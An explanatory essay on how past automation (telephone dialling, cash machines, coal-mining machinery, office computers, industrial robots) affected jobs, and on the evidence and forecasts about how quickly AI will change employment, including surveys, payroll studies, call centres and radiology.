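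The census is taken every ten years, so it doesn't show what happened to people in between. The Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities about a year after they lost their jobs. Eighteen were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many of those who had found work had first been unemployed for a time, and then earned less than before.

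Older operators lost the most because they had meant to stay. A nineteen-year-old who planned to work until she married could learn to type instead, but the telephone exchange was one of the few employers that offered a woman of thirty-five anything like a career, and her experience was worth little elsewhere.

### Why AT&T took until 1978

Around 1940, Congress heard testimony expressing fear that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. AT&T didn't replace its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island, California, until 1978. That was almost sixty years after it installed its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia, and eighty-nine years after Almon Strowger invented the automatic switch.

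Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose to study AT&T partly because the usual explanations for slow adoption did not apply. The company had plenty of capital, made its own equipment, and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s. The first tests showed no real savings over a good operator. Its engineers did not recommend the machines for large cities until 1917, when they expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators there.

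Part of the delay came from how much else depended on operators. They helped callers who didn't know the number, timed calls and wrote the tickets from which the company prepared its bills. Before a city could do without them, AT&T had to replace every telephone, rewire or rebuild the exchange, print new directories, teach the public to dial and find other ways of billing. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers on the dial to let them dial the first letters of the exchange.

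The other reason was that the machines saved most in large places. A network with *Q* subscribers has

*Q × (Q − 1) ÷ 2*

possible connections. With 500 subscribers that is about 125,000, and with 10,000 it is about 50 million. An exchange with 20 times the subscribers therefore has 400 times the possible connections. The cost of operators doesn't rise quite that steeply, since most people call the same few friends and shops, but it does rise faster than the number of customers. By 1940 AT&T and the independent companies had brought dialling to 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample, at least in part, but to only 7 per cent of those outside the largest five hundred. Small places had to wait until the equipment became cheap enough or the town grew.

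Being a regulated monopoly with little competition probably doesn't explain why AT&T was slow. Regulation rewarded it for spending on equipment, and the state-run telephone services in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991) were just as slow.

Slow adoption across a country can consist of thousands of sudden changes, each in a different town. Catalina was still using a switchboard half a century after Lawrence replaced its own, but that did not help the operators in Lawrence.

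### When cheaper work brings more of it

Cash machines are the usual counterexample. They took over much of what bank tellers did, yet the number of tellers in the United States did not fall for about thirty years. The economist James Bessen explains why in *Learning by Doing* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers spent less time counting out cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

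A short formula shows how the two changes combine:

*jobs afterwards = jobs before × (1 − share of labour saved) × (1 + growth in output)*

Teller labour per urban branch fell by 35 per cent, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Together, these figures imply that urban branches lost about 7 per cent of their tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the additional branches made up for most of the cut. Bessen's national count, which includes small towns, rose from about 500,000 tellers in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Total employment in the United States grew by about 40 per cent over the same period, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

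Banks also opened new branches because states, and then Congress, lifted restrictions in the 1980s and 1990s on where they could open them. Some of the expansion would have happened without cash machines.

Then customers began to bank on their phones. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, but customers still visited branches. Phones removed much of the reason to visit, so banks closed branches, and by 2023 there were about 350,000 tellers, more than a third fewer than in 2010. People who cite tellers as proof that automation is harmless usually end their account at 2010, much as Fairless ended his at 1950.

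The formula also shows why it matters whether a machine takes over a whole job or one task. If the machine saves 35 per cent of the labour, output has to grow by a little over half to keep everyone employed. If it saves 80 per cent, as AT&T hoped, output has to grow to five times its original level.

Whether output grows that much depends mostly on how customers respond to a lower price. Suppose a company has 100 workers who handle 1,000 orders a day and charges $10 an order, of which $6 goes on wages and $4 on everything else. A machine halves the labour in each order and costs $1 an order to run. The cost per order falls to $8, and the company passes the whole saving on to customers. The table shows two ways they might respond.

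| | Before the machine | Customers buy 10% more | Customers buy 120% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an order | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Orders a day | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| Workers needed per 1,000 orders | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Workers employed | 100 | 55 | 110 |

The machine and its price are the same in both cases, but in one, 45 people lose their jobs, and in the other, the company hires ten more.

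For all 100 workers to keep their jobs, orders have to double, but the price has fallen by just a fifth, because wages were only part of the cost and the machine has to be paid for. Each 1 per cent off the price would have to raise sales by about 3 per cent. Customers respond that strongly when a product is new or has been too expensive for most people. Bessen has argued that cotton cloth, steel and cars all went through such a phase, in which employment grew for decades alongside rapid mechanisation. Once people have enough clothes, they don't buy twice as many just because shirts are cheaper, and further savings in labour start to reduce the number of jobs.

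### Coal miners

Coal mining is an example of the first response. Between 1902 and 1939 American soft-coal miners doubled their output per hour, but the country burned only about 50 per cent more coal, so the miners' total hours fell by about a quarter. Most of the machinery was still to come in 1939, when 28 per cent of soft coal was mined mechanically, according to Salvoti (1941) in *Mechanization Continues to Cut Coal Mining Costs*.

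After the war, mine owners brought in machines to load coal as well as cut it, and later machines that did both at once. In 1950 about 416,000 men mined 516 million tons of soft coal. In 1960 about 169,000 men mined 416 million tons. Output per man had roughly doubled, from about 1,240 tons a year to about 2,450. At the 1960 rate, 210,000 men could have mined the 1950 output. So about 206,000 of the 247,000 lost jobs would have disappeared even if sales had held steady. The loss of customers to oil and gas accounts for the other 41,000 or so.

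*Major Changes In Capital Goods Used In Underground Production Of Bituminous Coal* (1968), a mining engineers' paper, attributes part of the gain in output per man to better supervision and to concentrating the work in fewer places underground, and calls it foolish to attribute all of it to machines. But the paper adds that the concentration would have been impossible without the big machines, which needed fewer, better-trained men.

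Cheaper coal did little to bring the jobs back. Output per hour kept rising by slightly over 4 per cent a year for 45 years, according to Darmstadter's *Productivity Change in U.S. Coal Mining*. At that rate it multiplies almost sixfold. The inflation-adjusted price at the mine fell by more than 60 per cent between 1979 and 1997, according to Flynn's *Impact of Technological Change and Productivity*. Production rose by only about 40 per cent over the same period, and some of that would have come from population growth anyway. By then most coal went to power stations, which burn more only when people use more electricity.

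The miners' union, led by John L. Lewis, accepted the machines in return for high wages and a payment from the owners on every ton of coal, which went into a fund for pensions and medical care. The bargain was good for miners who kept their jobs or were about to retire, but it did much less for a forty-year-old who lost his job in a valley with no other employer. Many such men left for the factory cities of the North.

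Telephone operating and coal mining both became much smaller occupations. But displaced operators lived in towns full of shops and offices that hired women like them, while miners lived where they did because of the mines.

### Shrinking without dismissing anyone

Fairless used office workers as a second example, pointing out that the number of accountants had grown by 71 per cent in the 1940s as electronic business machines spread. When large computers reached offices a few years later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent interviewers to 20 companies that had installed them between 1954 and 1956. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) reported what happened to about 2,800 employees who had done the work the computers took over, such as posting records, filing and operating punched-card machines.

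The computers saved labour. One insurance office had taken four days to process 141,000 premium bills. With the computer it processed 200,000 in two days, cutting the time per bill by nearly two-thirds. A year after installation, the affected departments employed 25 per cent fewer people, a reduction of about 700 jobs, but the companies had laid off only nine people.

Most of the reduction came from people who left of their own accord. Nearly one in six of the 2,800 had resigned, retired, died or gone on leave, and the companies had moved about a third to other positions, many of them in the same department. The companies could manage this because the whole process, from first considering a computer to running it normally, took almost three years on average, and during that time they stopped filling many vacancies.

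AT&T's operators also resigned in large numbers, but the company couldn't shrink its workforce in advance by leaving their jobs unfilled, because an exchange needed its full staff until the minute of the cutover. The telephone companies instead hired temporary operators for the last months. If 40 per cent of operators left each year and nobody replaced them, 60 of every 100 would remain after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three. That 78 per cent cut, in about the time it took to prepare an exchange, is almost exactly what AT&T's engineers expected to save. But young newcomers resigned most often, so even a long hiring freeze would have left the older women in place.

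When a company shrinks by attrition, its employees keep their jobs, but the people it would have hired next lose out. Total employment in the 17 offices for which Weinberg had figures grew by 7 per cent between the end of 1953 and the end of 1957, while clerical employment in the country as a whole grew by 15 per cent. The offices averaged about 4,000 employees each, so growing at the national rate would have added roughly 5,000 more jobs across the 17 of them, many times the number lost in the departments affected by the computers. Most of the gap must have had causes other than the computers, or have come from caution about hiring that went well beyond those departments.

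Only 52 of the 915 employees in the computer departments had come from the work the machines replaced. Companies mostly chose men aged 25 to 34 with some college education, often former accountants, and promoted few women or older clerks to this work. Seniority rules made older employees less likely than younger ones to be moved, but some managers already believed that older people couldn't adapt, and Weinberg thought the computers might have made them more reluctant to hire or promote anyone over a certain age.

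These were big companies in growing industries, such as insurance and aircraft, in prosperous years. They could afford to be generous, and the computers had so far affected only about 5 per cent of their office staff. The Bureau did not look at smaller companies or at competitors without computers. Still, the computers did create new work inside these offices. Eight of them used the computers to produce reports that had been too expensive before, for example on how efficiently a power station was running, and people were needed to prepare the data and read the results. American offices were still adding clerks in the 1980s.

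### Robots and jobs

Studies of a single occupation can't show how machines affect total employment, because the people displaced may take jobs that others would have had. Economists have tried to measure the overall effect of industrial robots. The best-known attempt, *Robots and Jobs* (2020) by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007.

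Nobody had counted robots town by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how exposed each place was. They divided each industry's new robots among places according to where that industry's workers had lived before the robots came. A town full of car workers counted as heavily exposed, and one full of hotel workers hardly at all. To avoid mistaking an industry's own troubles for the effect of robots, they used how fast European industries adopted robots as a guide to what the technology made possible.

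Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. If about 60 in every 100 people of working age have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to about 1,670 people, and 0.2 per cent of those is a little over three, so each robot eliminated about three jobs. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period they studied, which was more than a decade. That makes about 400,000 lost jobs in all, well under 1 per cent of American employment.

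The effect within a heavily exposed area was larger than the national figure. Other places gain some of what such an area loses, because they can buy cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for this with a model of trade between areas, so the national estimate depends on the model as well as the data. It also depends heavily on the car industry, which bought a large share of the robots and had other problems that helped to empty Detroit. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for Chinese imports and the earlier decline of manufacturing, but it's difficult to be sure that such adjustments are large enough.

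Other economists reached different conclusions. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although less skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. Feigenbaum and Gross, summarizing research on individual companies, note that those that buy robots often end up with more employees. This is compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's result if those companies take orders from rivals, as the big carmakers did from Studebaker, and add fewer jobs than the rivals lose.

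Thirty years after it began studying automation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics called the relationship between technology and employment "by no means clear" (*Technological change and employment*, 1987). Newer studies have better data but still disagree about the total effect on employment, though they agree more about who is affected.

In Germany, which has far more robots per factory worker than the United States, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment between 1994 and 2014, but that growth in services made up for it. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. Most stayed with the same employer, often in a different role, and the factories shrank by hiring fewer young people. When American telephone exchanges were automated, young people found other work, but the women already working as operators were worse off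 because the telephone company needed all of them until the day of the change and very few afterward.

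## Do these precedents show how fast AI will change work?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor think these precedents are at least a rough guide. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they class AI with electricity and the internet and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. Critics answer that no earlier machine could do so many kinds of work or help reorganise the workplaces it entered, so the old delays may not recur.

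### The case for delay

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products, and in adoption, people and companies decide to use them. Each process has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and the economy changes only with adoption. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides adoption into early use by individuals and a later stage in which organisations adapt their work to the tool.

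The slides also show how small the second stage could look while the first was growing quickly. About 40 per cent of American adults used AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI made each of those hours a third more productive, output per hour across the economy would see a one-time rise of 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. Use at work has grown since, but the gain can still be calculated the same way.

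Economic writers began citing Paul David's account of the dynamo almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared. In *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, Pethokoukis (2023) wrote two months after ChatGPT's release that AI was everywhere but in the productivity statistics, "at least so far". Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and says the AI revolution is less than five years old and could take a century. Lambert works on AI models and is not sceptical of them.

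The thesis that AI is a normal technology does not depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers that if they had accepted the idea because GPT-5 disappointed them, they might have misunderstood it. So fast progress in the laboratory doesn't refute the thesis either. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that speed up the making of better AI systems. That condition is fair, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, just as David's refusal to date the surge did for his.

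### The case for a break with the past

Factory owners had to rebuild before they got the full benefit of electric motors, while a person needs only a phone to use a chatbot. AI has also spread far faster than motors did, with more than a billion people using it four years after ChatGPT came out.

AI could take years to change work even though it needs no new buildings. New software didn't need them either, yet companies got the largest gains only after years of retraining and redesign.

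The better argument that AI could change work faster than these precedents suggest is based on agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as writing, testing and repairing a piece of software. Agents might be able to connect a company's old databases or write its new procedures. If they can, the complementary investment gets cheaper as the technology improves. The earlier technologies did not reduce the cost of complementary investment in this way. An electric motor, for example, could not draw up plans for a single-storey factory.

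How close agents are to this depends on the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. This was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

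Models did much worse on tasks with no known correct answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding how an insurance office should work once software reads the claims seems closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug. So agents can probably already do much of the programming in a reorganisation, but are poor at choosing which reorganisation to attempt.

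In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. A simple way to get there, theahura suggests, is to pay people to record themselves doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings. Once AI can do everything, theahura calls it "almost tautological" that no jobs would be left. This leaves out the comparative advantage that Herbert Simon pointed to, which would leave people some work, though perhaps not at a wage they could live on.

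Another reply, *ai is not normal technology* on the forum LessWrong, argues that slow early effects do not show that AI is an ordinary technology, because effects might well arrive gradually at first whether or not it is one. This is right, so the small effects so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view less than they may seem to.

### Forecasters who were too slow

Most of the forecasters in earlier episodes expected too much too soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that the errors were mostly underestimates. The table groups some of the results by the kind of claim.

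| Kind of claim | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Todd: AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026 |
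| Sales | Superforecasters, people with the best record on world events: OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion of annualised revenue between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July, on Todd's count |
| Working use | Most forecasters: AI would assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Labour outcome | Most forecasters, including Todd: no large effect on employment or national output by now | No large effect |

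Forecasters were furthest out on capability, by decades in one case, and closest on jobs, where they had expected little.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the first five to fall due, only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. Prominent predictions tend to be bold, so a poor score is not surprising, but three of the four misses were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year.

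*AI 2027* is a deliberately detailed scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts and put real progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 per cent. Progress was therefore slower than the boldest forecasters expected, but faster than nearly everyone else expected.

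METR's chart has flaws, though the trend has survived scrutiny so far. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even METR's own staff have revised their expectations sharply. Cotra, who works there, guessed in January that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks, makes the January guess look reasonable.

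A 27-hour horizon may not hold for work inside a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. For the same models at 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 41 times Google's. At the frontier in September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, while the OpenAI estimate was 133 times shorter, at about 12 minutes.

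Naam lists three objections: the index behind the extrapolation may be the wrong one, Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies, and some of the tasks people gave the models may have been impossible. All three would shrink the gap, but their effects would have to be very large to close it. A similar gap appeared at Hamtramck, where robots that worked elsewhere painted each other, but nobody published a figure for it.

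### What companies and workers report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest survey of companies, covering nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Roughly 70 per cent of the companies had adopted AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years.

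The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity up by 1.4 per cent, output up by 0.8 per cent and employment down by 0.7 per cent. These figures are roughly consistent, since making 0.8 per cent more with 0.7 per cent fewer people raises output per person by 1.5 per cent. That is about half a percentage point a year, half the size of the productivity revival of the late 1990s. A 0.7 per cent fall across the whole American workforce of about 160 million would mean 1.1 million fewer jobs by about the end of 2028. John Snyder claimed losses of nearly twice as many jobs each year in the 1960s, when the workforce was less than half the size.

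Yotzov and colleagues also asked employees, who expected AI to *raise* employment by 0.5 per cent. Neither group has much of a track record. Executives decide how many people to hire, which is a reason to trust their forecasts more, but the executives of the 1950s were no better than anyone else at predicting how automation would affect their payrolls.

In a second survey, of 734 American corporate executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow, mostly a matter of buying subscriptions. Large companies expected to cut routine clerical jobs, and small ones expected to add technical staff. The companies also had a productivity paradox, which Baslandze and colleagues attribute to a delay before the gains reach revenue. Unlike companies in earlier waves of technology, though, the typical company surveyed was buying little new equipment for its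 workers.

That last finding is consistent with either fast or slow change. Companies may not need to buy much equipment, which would remove one of the main causes of past delays. Or they may have bought the chatbot but not yet begun the redesign that would require equipment, like the mill at Taftville, which installed new motors but kept its old belts. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

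The clearest early evidence on individual workers comes from Denmark, where registers record everybody's pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and matched their answers to the registers. After ChatGPT arrived, pay changed by nearly the same amount for chatbot users and non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours above 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, or a little over an hour in Denmark's 37-hour week.

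The study ended in 2024, when the tools were far weaker, and it followed only people who already had jobs, so it could not measure effects on people whom employers decided not to hire. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a more recent paper from the investment firm Apollo, does find an effect on pay. It used logs of what people did with Anthropic's Claude to rank 321 occupations by actual use, and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the heavily exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment.

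Their results for subgroups are a reason not to accept that number uncritically. They put the decline for service workers at 24.3 per cent, which seems too large to have come from chatbots in two years. The figure may partly reflect something else that happened to low-paid workers after 2023, such as the end of the post-pandemic scramble for staff.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of displacement comes from payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records of individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. They sorted occupations by how much of their work AI could do, with software development and customer service near the top, and tracked employment by age group.

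Because a company in trouble might cut all kinds of staff, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in jobs more and less exposed to AI while controlling for changes at each company as a whole. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady. The declines were concentrated where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid, and the pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology companies.

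The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data to June, put the gap at about 19 per cent. Quasa's *AI's 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026) points out that this figure compares the number of young workers in exposed jobs with the number there would be if those jobs had grown as fast as others. For example, if companies had 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in others, and the second group grew to 110, a 19 per cent gap would leave the exposed group at 89 instead of 110. Of those 21 missing jobs, 11 would be jobs that were lost and 10 would be jobs that were never added.

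Most of the shortfall came from weaker hiring, not dismissals, as in the offices that installed computers in the 1950s and the German factories that bought robots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the pattern descriptive and do not claim to have proved that AI caused it. Their comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole company, but not for those that hit a single kind of job. For example, higher interest rates after 2022 led many companies to drop software projects, and a bank that did so would have hired fewer young programmers with or without AI.

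If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, the effect should show up among new graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for it in the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They chose summer because graduates' unemployment peaks then, and 2026 because it might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to have an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu counted people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job.

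The two results can both be right. Suppose 30 of every 100 new graduates would normally take highly exposed jobs. A 19 per cent shortfall means about six of them don't. If five of those six find something else, as most young women did after telephone exchanges switched to dialling, graduate unemployment rises by about one percentage point, and a household survey could easily miss that. The five may still be worse off, since people who start in a lower-paid occupation often take years to catch up.

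In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, or by 2030. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson is building a live dashboard of entry-level employment with Nela Richardson of ADP.

### Call centres

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Customer support seems better suited to chatbots than any other large occupation, but the industry is shrinking slowly.

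*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs, puts global headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, a fall of about 2 per cent a year. Headcount fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, most steeply in the last, but in none of the 62 before that, going back to 2009. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to rise and fall with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or declined while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely cause.

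Call centre employment grew, however, in the Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call centre workers. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J. C. Punongbayan, reports that contact centres and related services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7 per cent, bringing the total to 1.68 million.

The figures may not conflict. The decline Revelio found began in rich countries, and companies there may be sending the calls that chatbots can't handle to cheaper workers abroad. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, saying of offshoring that AI "is fueling its expansion". The Philippine figure also comes from the industry's own association and covers back-office services as well as phone calls.

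Punongbayan cautions against reading too much into the growth, because the industry might have grown faster without AI. The association once aimed for the wider outsourcing industry to employ 2.5 million workers by 2028, which would have required growth of 9.6 per cent a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4 per cent a year. The lower forecast could reflect AI, an unrealistic earlier target, or the bills in the US Congress to keep call centres in the country.

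The number of jobs that survive depends on how much work AI saves and how many more calls it brings. In one experiment that Punongbayan cites, an AI assistant helped support workers resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour, with the least experienced gaining most. Customers would then have to raise 15 per cent more issues to keep everyone employed, which is possible in a growing business. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of support by 25 to 50 per cent. If all of that saving came from labour, call volumes would have to rise by between a third and 100 per cent, but people don't phone their bank twice as often because the bank can answer more cheaply.

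Revelio also followed some of the people who left call centres in middle-income countries. Only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### Radiology, from a forecast to a payroll

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His forecast combined a claim about what AI could do with a claim about jobs, and the two have turned out very differently.

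Hinton was right about the direction of AI's capability, but early. The strongest evidence is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The trial compared this with a method in which software first scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's markings to help. Screening with the software caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent with the usual two readers, without more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with the software, though that difference could have been chance.

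Earlier results from the same trial showed a 44 per cent cut in the number of readings, because the design gave most scans one reader instead of two. Two readers for each of 100 scans would make 200 readings. A 44 per cent cut leaves 112, so about 88 scans in every hundred had one reader and 12 had two.

A radiologist still read every scan, however, and the labour saving came from dropping the second reader. American hospitals generally use only one reader, so the same software would help hospitals in Ohio catch more cancers than before but would save far less labour there than in Sweden.

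Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025, counted more than 700 AI models for radiology that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale, though clearance does not show how many are in use. In a 2024 survey of the European Society of Radiology's members, 48 per cent of respondents said they used AI, up from 20 per cent in 2018. People interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, and "use" could mean one program for one kind of scan.

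American hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Mousa reports that they offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. Radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, some 48 per cent higher than in 2015. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, that Hinton now accepts that the prediction about jobs was wrong.

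Part of the explanation is that radiologists spend much of their time on work other than reading images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which they spent 36 per cent of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the reading time for every kind of image, it would save 18 per cent of their working time, which hospitals could fill by doing 22 per cent more work. Demand for scans has been growing for decades as populations age, and doctors tend to order more when scans are read faster. Rules and insurance also keep radiologists in demand, because someone has to sign the report and take responsibility for a missed tumour.

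But radiologists in 2026 may be in the position bank tellers were in around 2000, before customers stopped going to branches. If regulators allowed software to sign off normal scans without a radiologist, the calculation above would change a lot.

### When one step gets faster

Radiologists spend only part of their day reading images, and many other jobs also have steps that AI doesn't speed up. In scientific research, for example, if AI shortens the reading and analysis, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

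The limit is easy to calculate. If AI speeds up a share *s* of a project by a factor of *k*, the project takes

*(1 − s) + s/k*

of the time it took before. Suppose reading, analysis and writing take 40 per cent of a biologist's time on a project and laboratory work takes 60. Making the first part ten times faster cuts the total to 64 per cent, so the biologist finishes about one and a half times as many projects. Making it infinitely fast would cut the total only to 60 per cent. Programmers and mathematicians have no laboratory to wait for, and a computer can check much of their work, which is probably why AI has changed their jobs first. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT's FutureTech group, gave an interview on the subject whose title describes the usual order: Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*.

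### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Employers have started to cite AI when they announce job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that compiles such announcements, counted 1.2 million announced cuts in the United States in 2025, and employers cited AI for about 55,000 of them. In an ordinary month, American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people, most of them without an announcement.

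The reason a company gives for job cuts is poor evidence on its own. An executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, would rather tell investors that AI is the cause. Armour's "Automation Fund" of 1959 likewise followed plant closures that had little to do with automation. Other executives may not mention AI, to avoid a fight with staff or politicians.

Announcements also tend to mix causes. TP, a large call centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through what Revelio describes as an AI and cost-reduction programme, and outsiders can't tell how much of that would come from AI.

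An outsider with the right figures could often work out how many of a company's job cuts AI could explain. Suppose a company has 1,000 support staff who answer 50,000 queries a week, or 50 each. It dismisses 400 of them and attributes the cuts to AI. If queries have meanwhile fallen to 35,000 because customers left, 700 people could have handled them at the old rate. Lost business then explains 300 of the 400 cuts, and AI or harder work by the remaining staff explains at most 100.

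Two further checks on whether automation caused a layoff are whether the system was already in daily use or only on order, and whether the company later refills the jobs, at home or through a contractor abroad. In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered and began recruiting people for customer service again. In 2025 New York State began asking employers directly, adding a question about automation to the notice they must file before a mass layoff.

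### Measurements that could separate the two readings

The measurements in the table should differ depending on whether Narayanan and Kapoor or their critics are right. Test scores and numbers of users can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them to rise quickly.

| Measurement | If AI follows electricity and computers | If AI breaks with them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all working hours in which people use AI | Creeps up by a point or two a year, mostly in software and office work | Multiplies within a few years, in most industries |
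| Length of task that models finish reliably on real work, compared with tests | The gap stays wide or grows | The gap closes |
| A company's gain one year after buying AI, compared with several years after | Small at first, several times larger later | Large within the first year |
| Spending on retraining, consultants and redesign for each dollar of AI | Several dollars, and slow to fall | Falls quickly as agents take over the redesign |
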